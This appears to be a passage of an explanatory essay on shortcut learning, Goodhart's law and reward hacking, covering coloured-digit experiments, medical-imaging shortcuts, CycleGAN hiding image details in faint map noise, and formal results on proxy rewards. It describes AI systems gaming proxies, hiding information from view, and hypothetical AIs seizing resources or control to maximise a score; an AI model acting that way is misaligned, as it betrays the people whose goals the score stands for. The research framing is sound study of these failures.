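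One illustration is a person learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from photographs. Every photograph of a fire truck has a small horizontal blue line in the corner, and no other photograph does. The person might conclude that the word means "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line". If the line is turned upright, only the "horizontal blue line" rule fails to identify the fire truck. If it is painted green instead, both rules that mention blue fail, and if it is erased, all three fail.

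Thesing and colleagues conjecture that networks in general learn false structures that are simpler than the true one but unstable, which would explain adversarial examples. The blue line fits this well, because erasing it changes only a few pixels. The location rule for stars and moons is just as false but much more stable, since the answer changes only when an object moves into another quarter of the picture. A shortcut's sharpness therefore depends on how much the input must change to alter the cue.

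### Why training settles on shortcuts

The loss function partly explains why networks learn shortcut rules. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two classes, the slope of this loss with respect to the network's score has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a network has learned a cue that gives the right answer on every training image, the slope is close to zero and training does almost nothing to make it learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

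A few exceptions to a shortcut cue keep the network learning after it has found the cue, provided that it can learn a better feature. Suppose the cue is right for 90% of the training examples, and the network predicts the cue's answer with 90% confidence. Each example that agrees with the cue pushes the cue's weight up with strength 0.1, and each exception pushes it down with strength 0.9. There are nine times as many agreeing examples, so the two groups cancel. But both groups push up the weight of any feature that is always right.

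Geirhos and colleagues list the loss as one of four ingredients, along with the architecture, the training data and the optimiser, which updates the weights. Optimisers based on gradient descent tend to find simple functions first, and large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share. More data rarely helps by itself. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a collection ten times as large will mostly show cows on grass too.

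A network that learns a shortcut can also forget the intended feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measures the two effects separately in image classifiers by retraining parts of them. Earlier layers typically contributed more to encoding the shortcut, and later layers to forgetting the intended feature. Neither effect was confined to a single layer, so repairing any one layer would not remove the shortcut in every network.

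### Colour first, digits later

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied how a network moves between a shortcut and the intended rule during training. In their main test, networks classify coloured handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and 90% of the low digits are red while 90% of the high digits are green. The networks learned colour quickly at the start, and digit shape became dominant only later.

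Colour has an advantage early in training because it accounts for more of the variation in the images than digit class does. Differences between the average red and the average green image made up 25.43% of the total variance in pixel values, compared with 16.61% for differences between the two digit classes. Li and colleagues show that, early in training, a simple network responds most strongly to the directions in which the data vary most.

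They model the rest of training as a game in which every training example is a player. An example can influence the weights through digit shape or through colour, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and a few examples switch at random. Let w_s and w_c measure how much training the shape and colour parts of the network have had, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much they interfere. The payoffs are:

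| | Update follows shape | Update follows colour |
|---|---|---|
| Example uses shape | 1 + γw_c − w_s | −γ(1 + γw_c − w_s) |
| Example uses colour | γ(1 − w_c − γw_s) | 1 − w_c − γw_s |

The simulations start from w_s = 0.02 and w_c = 0.4, which represents a network that has already learned some colour. With γ = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, each example's payoff is 1.18 if all examples use shape and 0.59 if all use colour. In an even mixture, the average payoff is about 0.30 for examples that use shape and 0.44 for those that use colour. Colour therefore spreads unless more than about 57% of the examples already use shape. The population can get stuck on colour even though every example would have a higher payoff if they all used shape.

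Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network trained on the whole dataset at once ends up classifying every example by colour, while one trained on small random batches ends up classifying every example by shape if the dataset is large enough. In full-batch training, the same average update applies to all examples. Random batches vary, and some happen to contain mostly examples that the network classifies by shape, so shape works well in those batches.

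In the experiment, a network trained on the full batch scored 97.10% on test images, and one trained on batches of 128 scored 98.06%. The test images had the same link between colour and class as the training images, so a network that used only colour would have scored about 90%. Both networks had evidently learned a good deal about the digits. If all their errors fell on the tenth of images with the misleading colour, the full-batch network got about 29% of those wrong and the small-batch network about 19%. Li and colleagues also measured the bias towards colour directly, on images where colour and digit disagree, and it fell as the batches got smaller. Random noise in the images strengthened the bias.

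The model assumes that a network has separate parts for colour and shape. Li and colleagues found some support for this in a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer, where three units were enough to identify the digit class and a fourth was enough to identify the colour. The model also allows only one shortcut and one intended feature, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its random groups only approximate real batches. The model plausibly explains why noise in training can help, but results on coloured digits are weak evidence that smaller batches would remove shortcuts from large models.

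### Shortcuts that networks do not take

A cue that predicts the label doesn't always become a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise sounds that came with a planted background, such as birdsong with wind or applause with laughter. For four of the five pairs, the networks did better when the background was present, which suggests they had learned to use it. For the fifth, a dog with a ticking clock, there was no such evidence.

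Language models show a similar unevenness. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose when to search for information and when to run Python code. The experimenters added a tag resembling a web index number to factual questions in the training set. When the tag appeared on maths problems, the agents' unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. In the reverse experiment, code-related cues planted in the maths training problems raised unnecessary use of Python on factual questions by at most 3.8 points, although the imbalance in the training data was the same. So the strength of the correlation can't be the only thing that decides whether an agent learns a shortcut.

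Timing may be another factor. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) attributes reliance on colour, texture and background partly to how well these cues predict the label early in training, and not only to the type of network. Breaking the link between the cue and the label reduces this reliance. Degrading the images doesn't necessarily do so, because a blurred picture can still contain a highly predictive colour.

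### Hospitals, scanners and beer

In a popular but unverified story, a military network learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Geirhos and colleagues call the story a legend. There are many documented cases of such shortcuts in medicine.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff place on the patient during the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the network could predict it fairly well from the hospital alone.

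In a made-up example, two hospitals contribute the same number of X-rays, and 40% of the patients have pneumonia in one and 2% in the other. A network that recognises only the hospital gives each patient that hospital's pneumonia rate as a risk score. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the combined data and break ties with a coin toss, the sick patient ranks higher about 79% of the time. Within either hospital the figure is 50%, which is no better than chance.

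Researchers trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks were surprisingly accurate, although a knee contains no medical information about either habit. They picked up differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks learned others that they had previously ignored, so the attempts were only marginally successful. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

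Some of the same researchers had already trained a ResNet18 image classifier to name the clinical centre that produced a knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*). Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between the centres, so a network that can identify the centre can use it to make better guesses about the patient. This makes the centre a likely basis for the diet predictions, though it doesn't prove that the networks used it.

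Shortcuts can also arise because features of a disease often occur together. A University of Warwick team examined networks that predict a tumour's biology from microscope images, using more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of BRAF gene mutations, which often occur with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A network can predict the mutation by detecting the instability, but it is then unreliable for patients who have only one of the two. When the team tested networks within a single group, such as patients whose tumours all had the instability, accuracy fell substantially. For certain tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%.

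Large models that are pretrained on huge image collections and then adapted to many tasks still have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a benchmark called PathoROB, which tested 20 such models on 99,392 small tissue images from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Several models organised the images more by medical centre than by biology. When the benchmark's designers deliberately linked centres to labels, models with better access to the technical cues made more errors on the later task.

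The review warns against assuming that a model uses every cue it encodes. A pathology model may encode enough information to identify the hospital without using any of it for diagnosis. To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, keep the clinical content the same and see whether the prediction changes.

*Mask of Truth* describes experiments that covered parts of medical images to see which regions the networks used. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut, but this kind of test can miss one because a network can use the wrong feature within the right part of an image.

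### The signal hidden in CycleGAN's maps

In all these cases the cue was already in the data. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a pair of networks that created their own. (Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one.)

CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A network F turns a photograph x into a map, and a network G turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes F and G to produce realistic results. Training also minimises a reconstruction loss:

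||G(F(x)) − x|| + ||F(G(y)) − y||.

The loss is small if converting a photograph to a map and back reproduces the original photograph, and likewise for a map. The designers hoped that this would make F represent the photograph's content in the visible features of the map, such as roads and buildings.

A map doesn't show details such as roof colours and individual trees, so many different photographs match the same map. But the photographs reconstructed from the maps were nearly identical to the originals. In one original, a white roof had a pattern of black dots, and the same dots reappeared in the reconstruction even though the map was solid grey at that spot.

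Chu and colleagues suspected that the map contained the missing detail in a form too faint to see. When they increased the local contrast of the generated maps, fine variation appeared throughout areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this pattern.

They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much G's output changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 caused almost the maximum damage. Compressing the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels had little effect, so most of the information had to be in very fine, faint detail and not in the visible map.

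Chu and colleagues also tested how the code worked. They pasted a tree into a field in a photograph, then did the same at a different place in a second copy. They ran both copies through F and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees in the right places, so the hidden signals were almost additive. The signals were tied to their own image, though, and adding one to a different map did not always produce a tree.

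Training F amounts to training a network that produces adversarial examples for G, because the reconstruction loss has almost the same form as the objective of an adversarial attack. Chu and colleagues ran such an attack on G. They chose a target photograph x*, started from an unrelated map y and adjusted its pixels step by step to minimise ||G(y) − x*||. A change too faint to see made G produce the target photograph from virtually any map. Training also changes G, which an ordinary attack does not. The change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on, so G became easier to attack.

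CycleGAN's solution is sharp because G is extremely sensitive to its input. Changing the map by a few brightness levels can ruin the photograph G reconstructs from it. But the two networks together reconstruct nearly every photograph with low loss, including ones they never saw in training.

Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to hold the missing information, so that F would not need to hide it. Later, *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used CycleGAN to make artificial microscope images of cell nuclei and filtered out their finest detail. A second network trained on the filtered images became better at outlining nuclei. *StegoGAN* (2024) translates between image types that don't match one to one, and is designed to avoid adding objects that have no counterpart in the original.

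### Is "shortcut" just a name for rules people dislike?

One objection is that the network did exactly what it was trained to do, and that people call the result a shortcut only because they had a different rule in mind. Geirhos and colleagues partly agree, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that the network could not have learned from the star and moon pictures that it should use shape. Thesing and colleagues add that an unfamiliar rule may even be an advantage, because it may need less data and computing power than the human one or use information that people overlook.

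Li and colleagues prove that, under a formal definition, any classifier that is sometimes but not always wrong has a shortcut feature. The proof uses the classifier's own answers as that feature. By this definition, taking a shortcut means little more than making mistakes.

A claim that a network has learned a shortcut predicts how the network will fail. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each task tends to come with an irrelevant visual cue. The test then combines the cue for one task with the instruction for another. The experimenters count failures and also measure how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue, which they call the shortcut rate. A robot that follows the cue will keep attempting the same wrong task, while a clumsy robot would fail in many different ways.

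Researchers use the same reasoning in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment, which they learned of through a personal communication, in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for smell. We can conclude that the rats weren't telling the colours apart by sight without judging whether smell was a bad way to solve the maze.

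People still have to decide which conditions matter. If the designers of the star and moon task had wanted to sort objects by location, shape would have been the shortcut. This decision can be harder in medicine. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, notes that networks can estimate a patient's age from the image and that enlarged hearts are more common in older adults. A network that uses age may estimate risk sensibly, but a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient's heart is enlarged needs the network to measure the heart. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that forcing a model to ignore a factor can remove a shortcut, a legitimate medical difference or both.

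Testing a network under changed conditions reveals a shortcut only if the change affects the cues the network relies on. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined networks trained the way that was common early in the pandemic, on positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis, and most of the networks' performance came from such shortcuts. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital may not reveal these shortcuts, because the new X-rays can contain the same cues.

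## How optimisation moves towards extreme solutions

Testing a network on randomly chosen inputs shows how it behaves in typical cases. A search for a high score keeps the best-scoring of many candidates, so its result can depend entirely on an error that never appears in typical cases.

### One spike on a line

Suppose each candidate is a number x between 0 and 10, and its true value is x itself, which makes 10 the best candidate. A small ReLU network has learned the score

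x + 100·[ReLU(x − 3.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 3.6)].

The bracket is zero everywhere except between 3.4 and 3.6, where it forms a narrow tent. If the training points are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score is exactly right at all of them. At x = 3.5 the tent adds 10, so the score is 13.5 although the true value is 3.5.

The tent covers 2% of the range, so twenty random test points all miss it about two times in three. Only 0.7% of random candidates, those between about 3.465 and 3.535, score more than 10. But if a developer draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it will score more than 10 if any of them does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.993ⁿ, which is about 50% for n = 100 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

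| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is on the tent | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 51% | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 13.0 | 3.5 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates works much better than taking the first one. As the number of candidates grows, the top score keeps rising, but with 1,000 candidates the choice is worse than a random pick.

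### Following the slope

A search that follows slopes finds the spike more easily than random sampling does. The score rises between 0 and 3.5 and falls between 3.5 and 3.6, so a search that starts anywhere below 3.6 and moves uphill in small steps stops at 3.5. This range contains 36% of all starting points, while 0.7% of random candidates beat the intended best score.

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. A region that covers 2% of the range of each of d coordinates fills 0.02^d of the space. Suppose a candidate has ten coordinates, and the network applies the formula above to each and adds up the results. The intended best score is 100, but a candidate with 3.5 in every coordinate scores 135 and has a true value of 35. The region where all ten coordinates are on their tents fills about one part in 10^17 of the space, so a billion random candidates or tests would almost certainly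 miss it. A slope-following search that starts with every coordinate at zero reaches it directly. From a random starting point, the search ends with an average of 3.6 of the ten coordinates on a tent.

A search in small steps can reach the spike from outside only if the surrounding slopes lead towards it. If the score fell on the way to the spike from both sides, the search would have to start on the spike to find it. Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the concentric spheres had slopes to follow, and so found errors that ten million random samples had missed.

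### Extremes without a spike

An unintended solution can also lie at the end of a variable's range, on a surface with no spike. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. The system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them.

Suppose an assistant has ten hours to divide between writing a report and checking it, and the objective counts pages. The best-scoring plan is to spend all ten hours writing and none checking, because each hour of checking reduces the number of pages written, even though the objective doesn't penalise checking directly.

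Russell's remark needs the word "often" because a variable that doesn't compete with the score isn't pushed to an extreme. The assistant could choose any colour for the cover and score the same. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports the remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming, by which a linear function on a flat-sided region always has a maximum at a corner. This is a little weaker than Russell's conclusion. If the score is x and the region is a square, every point on the right-hand edge is a maximum, so y can have any value. Only a shared limit, such as the assistant's ten hours, forces the unscored variable to an extreme.

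Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the name *edge instantiation* for the same tendency in goals that people state in words. One of his examples responds to Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile and to teach it to them with pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. An AI can make the most smiles by making each one as small as possible, and the goal sets no minimum size.

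An *unforeseen maximum*, a broader idea also from Yudkowsky, is an option that scores higher than any the designer considered. The designer sees that the best-scoring option they thought of is good and concludes that a system that maximises the score will choose it, but the system searches a larger set. In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing what it observes, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could instead build devices that encrypt a simple, regular stream of data and later reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key appears and then compresses to almost nothing, a bigger gain than any scientific discovery would bring.

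The tent is an unforeseen maximum but not a case of edge instantiation, because 3.5 is in the middle of the range. Extreme solutions are also not always bad. In the tent example, the right answer, x = 10, is at the end of the range.

The smiley faces and the encrypted streams are thought experiments about systems far more capable than any that existed when Yudkowsky proposed them. They assume that the score keeps rising towards the strange option, that the system can carry it out, and that its search is thorough enough to find it. The second assumption matters for testing, because a system that can't yet build molecular smiley faces can only raise its score by making people happy. Its behaviour therefore looks right during development, but it gains other ways to raise its score when it becomes more capable.

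### Caps, bans and uncertainty

Limiting the score may not prevent extreme solutions. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the task is to fill a cauldron, and if the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four. A designer might instead give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. Yudkowsky replies that the system can never be quite sure the cauldron is full. If four buckets give a 99.9% chance that it is full and a whole team of robots refilling it gives 99.99%, using the team has the higher expected score.

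Capping the score has more mixed results on the tent. If the developer caps the score at 10, nothing improves, because candidates on the spike reach the cap while nearly all those on the tent fall just short of it. If the cap is 9, every candidate between 9 and 10 reaches it, along with a strip of the tent only 0.09 wide. A random choice among the tied candidates then lands on the tent about 8% of the time, and the average true value is 9.0, however many candidates the developer compares. A cap helps when it's low enough for many good options to reach it and nothing else in the system breaks the tie in favour of a bad one, as the small difference in probability does in the cauldron story.

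Another fix is to ban the bad option. Excluding the numbers from 3.4 to 3.6 solves the tent problem completely, because the score has no other errors. If there were a second tent at 6.5, the search would move there. In the cauldron story, the designer forbids the system from moving more than 50 kilograms, and the system builds other machines to do the carrying. How well a ban works depends on how many other high-scoring errors remain, which designers usually don't know.

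Goals that are modest from the start have a similar difficulty. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* agrees that Russell's remark isn't obvious when the target is an ordinary value, such as making 15 widgets instead of as many as possible. Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected value is

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average and var(v) the variance. A factory that makes 15 widgets on average has nothing left to gain from the second term. But it still gains from the first by making its output ever more regular, for example by adding spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. If the standard deviation is 3, the expected score is −9, and if it is 0.1, the score is −0.01.

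The formula also implies that this incentive shrinks as the score approaches its maximum of zero. At a score of −0.01, even perfect control can add only 0.01, and a modest penalty for effort or resource use would outweigh that. The argument is therefore strong when the objective has no such penalty, but adding one makes it much weaker.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* also questions the remark, arguing that a system will probably choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty can make an extreme plan less attractive, because the plan may fail, but it can also make more control attractive, as in the widget factory. It also doesn't protect against a mistake in the score itself. The search in the tent example correctly calculates that 3.5 scores 13.5, so there is no uncertainty to make it choose another value.

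### Goodhart's law

The pattern in the first table, where the true value rises and then falls as the search intensifies, is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it for monetary policy. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Exam results, for instance, normally reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to get high marks may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

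Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show how the pattern can arise without any spike in the reward. They study agents in small worlds with a finite number of states and actions. For each state s and action a, they count how often a policy takes that action in that state, and give later steps less weight:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

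where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The total reward of a policy is the sum of η(s, a)·R(s, a) over all pairs. It is linear in these visit frequencies, whatever the world is like.

The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. A linear reward has a constant slope across this solid, so at least one of its maxima is at a corner.

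In an example world with one decision and three actions, the policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle. Actions A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and proxy rewards of 8, 10 and 0. The agent starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Stage | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
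|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Path reaches the edge | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Path reaches the corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

At first the agent shifts probability from C to A and B, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. When the probability of C reaches zero, the path hits the edge of the triangle. The agent can then raise the proxy only by shifting probability from A to B, which lowers the true reward.

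Karwowski and colleagues compare the two rewards by the angle between them, measured within the space that contains the polytope. In the example it is about 47 degrees. As long as this angle is below 90 degrees and the path starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always raises the true reward. After that, the true reward can fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face. The proxy rises less steeply on each successive stretch because each new face is closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

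The angle explains why a slightly worse proxy can lead to completely different behaviour. If the other proxy rewards stay at 8 and 0, the proxy agrees perfectly with the true reward when B's proxy reward is 3.2, and the angle is zero. As B's proxy reward rises, the angle grows, but the best policy under the proxy is still "always A" until the angle passes about 37 degrees, where A and B tie at 8. Beyond that, the best policy under the proxy is "always B", and its true reward drops abruptly from 10 to 4. Karwowski and colleagues saw the same kind of jump from one corner to another in a world with two states and two actions.

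### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small worlds to see how common such a drop is. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each world they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make a series of worse proxies. They controlled the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the training pushes for proxy reward, by letting the agent act more or less randomly.

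The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. That share depends heavily on how the experimenters chose the rewards. They made proxies by mixing in random numbers, which designers don't do, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. The agents also stored a separate value for every state and action, with no neural network. A network adds further sources of error, such as a spike in the reward model between its training points.

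### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a rule for when to stop training. The designers first state the largest angle θ that they believe could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training continues as long as each step raises the proxy fast enough for the distance moved. It stops as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ||R₁||,

where ||R₁|| is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise anywhere. Above this limit, no true reward within the angle θ can be falling. Below it, at least one could be.

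In the example with three actions, the proxy rises by 7.5 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, but only 1.4 along the edge. With θ at 47 degrees, the limit is about 5.5, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is 6.7. If the designers had trusted the proxy to within 10 degrees, the limit would have been 1.3 and training would have continued to the corner, where the true reward is only 4.

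The rule prevented a fall in every experiment where it had the correct angle. But it is pessimistic, because it stops when any of the possible true rewards might fall, even if most would still rise. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. The loss was smallest in the worlds with random transitions, where the median was close to zero, and largest in the grids with a cliff.

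The rule requires the angle and the visit frequencies, both of which are hard to get. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. In large environments, the visit frequencies can only be estimated, and those estimates are noisy and hard to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

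### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that true utility is certain to fall under stronger assumptions. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system can first move every attribute to 5, which raises the total to 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total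 falls to 14.1.

The general theorem is that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy to the limit eventually pushes total value below any chosen level. It requires, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. In the recommendation example, the attributes cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited.

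Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a robot can't cause this loss if it keeps every unmentioned attribute constant. Nobody knows how to specify that for a long and unknown list of attributes, though. People can also regularly replace the proxy with one that covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Under these conditions, combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. The theorem therefore applies to a fixed objective that a system pursues without limit or correction.

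*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that when an objective scores only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them, the danger comes from competence, while simple or random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world into whatever state scores highest, and that state would probably have no place for people.

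In their model, a designer can make the second robot safe only by supplying enough information about what people want. They argue that the amount needed, measured in bits, is impractically large. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as comparing ten candidates was better than comparing one or 1,000.

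How far this applies to real systems depends on its assumptions, which are that the agent knows its environment, finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, and keeps the same objective throughout. Marklund and colleagues note that most examples of reward hacking so far have been benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption that the agent reaches a maximum. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

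A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward for each is 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. This reversal makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless here because it isn't worth more than either room the proxy includes.

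The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. It gives 0.5 to cleaning the attic with probability 1/2 and 0 to cleaning the kitchen for certain, while their true values are 0.5 and 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

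This is because policies with equal proxy reward lie on parallel flat slices through the polytope, and policies with equal true reward lie on their own set of parallel slices. If the two sets are tilted relative to each other at all, the two rewards rank some pair of nearby policies differently. Restricting the agent to good policies or to nearly deterministic ones doesn't help, because those sets still have some volume. A finite list of policies, as with the three rooms, always has a useful unhackable proxy.

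The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if the difference is tiny or training would never come across the two policies, and they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from the label whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic. A proxy can also do harm without ranking a bad output first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output if the proxy gives it a mediocre reward, above the current average but below the reward for the best output.

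### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers unhackability too restrictive because almost no realistic proxy has it. The paper starts from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy, such as ordinary driving, encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

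The tent fits this definition well. If the base policy picks x at random, the correlation between the score and the true value is 0.96. But the highest-scoring candidate has a true value of 3.5, which is lower than the base policy's average of 5. A high correlation over typical cases is therefore not enough to make a proxy safe to maximise.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Developers who train language models on human feedback already do this with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely an action has become. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend that the penalty instead compare how often the two policies reach whole situations, because a small change in steering can put a car somewhere it has never been. They also recommend the χ² divergence, which squares the ratio of new to old frequencies and so grows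 much faster when a policy concentrates on situations that were rare under the base policy.

A policy that spreads evenly over a fraction q of the base policy's probability mass has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) and a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1. For the honest candidates between 9 and 10, q is 0.1, so the KL penalty is 2.3 and the χ² penalty is 9. For the spike, the part of the tent that scores above 10, q is 0.007, so the penalties are 5.0 and 142. The spike's KL penalty is about twice that of the honest candidates, while its χ² penalty is about sixteen times as large.

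Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy minus a suitable χ² penalty is a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language model training, penalising visit frequencies gave better true reward in all four. The penalty also discourages good solutions that the base policy rarely tries. If x = 10 had been as rare as the spike, both would have received the same penalty.

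Later work builds on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a repaired proxy can't lead to a policy worse than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting an error in only one of them.

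## Sharp maxima in reward models and AI judges

A chatbot trained against a reward model can exploit errors in the model's scores. According to one hypothesis, many of these errors are narrow peaks in the score. If so, developers could prevent much reward hacking by keeping the chatbot away from regions where the score changes steeply, without identifying which answers are wrong.

### From comparisons to a policy

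A reward model, which learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, gives each response y to a prompt x a score r̃(x, y). The standard Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

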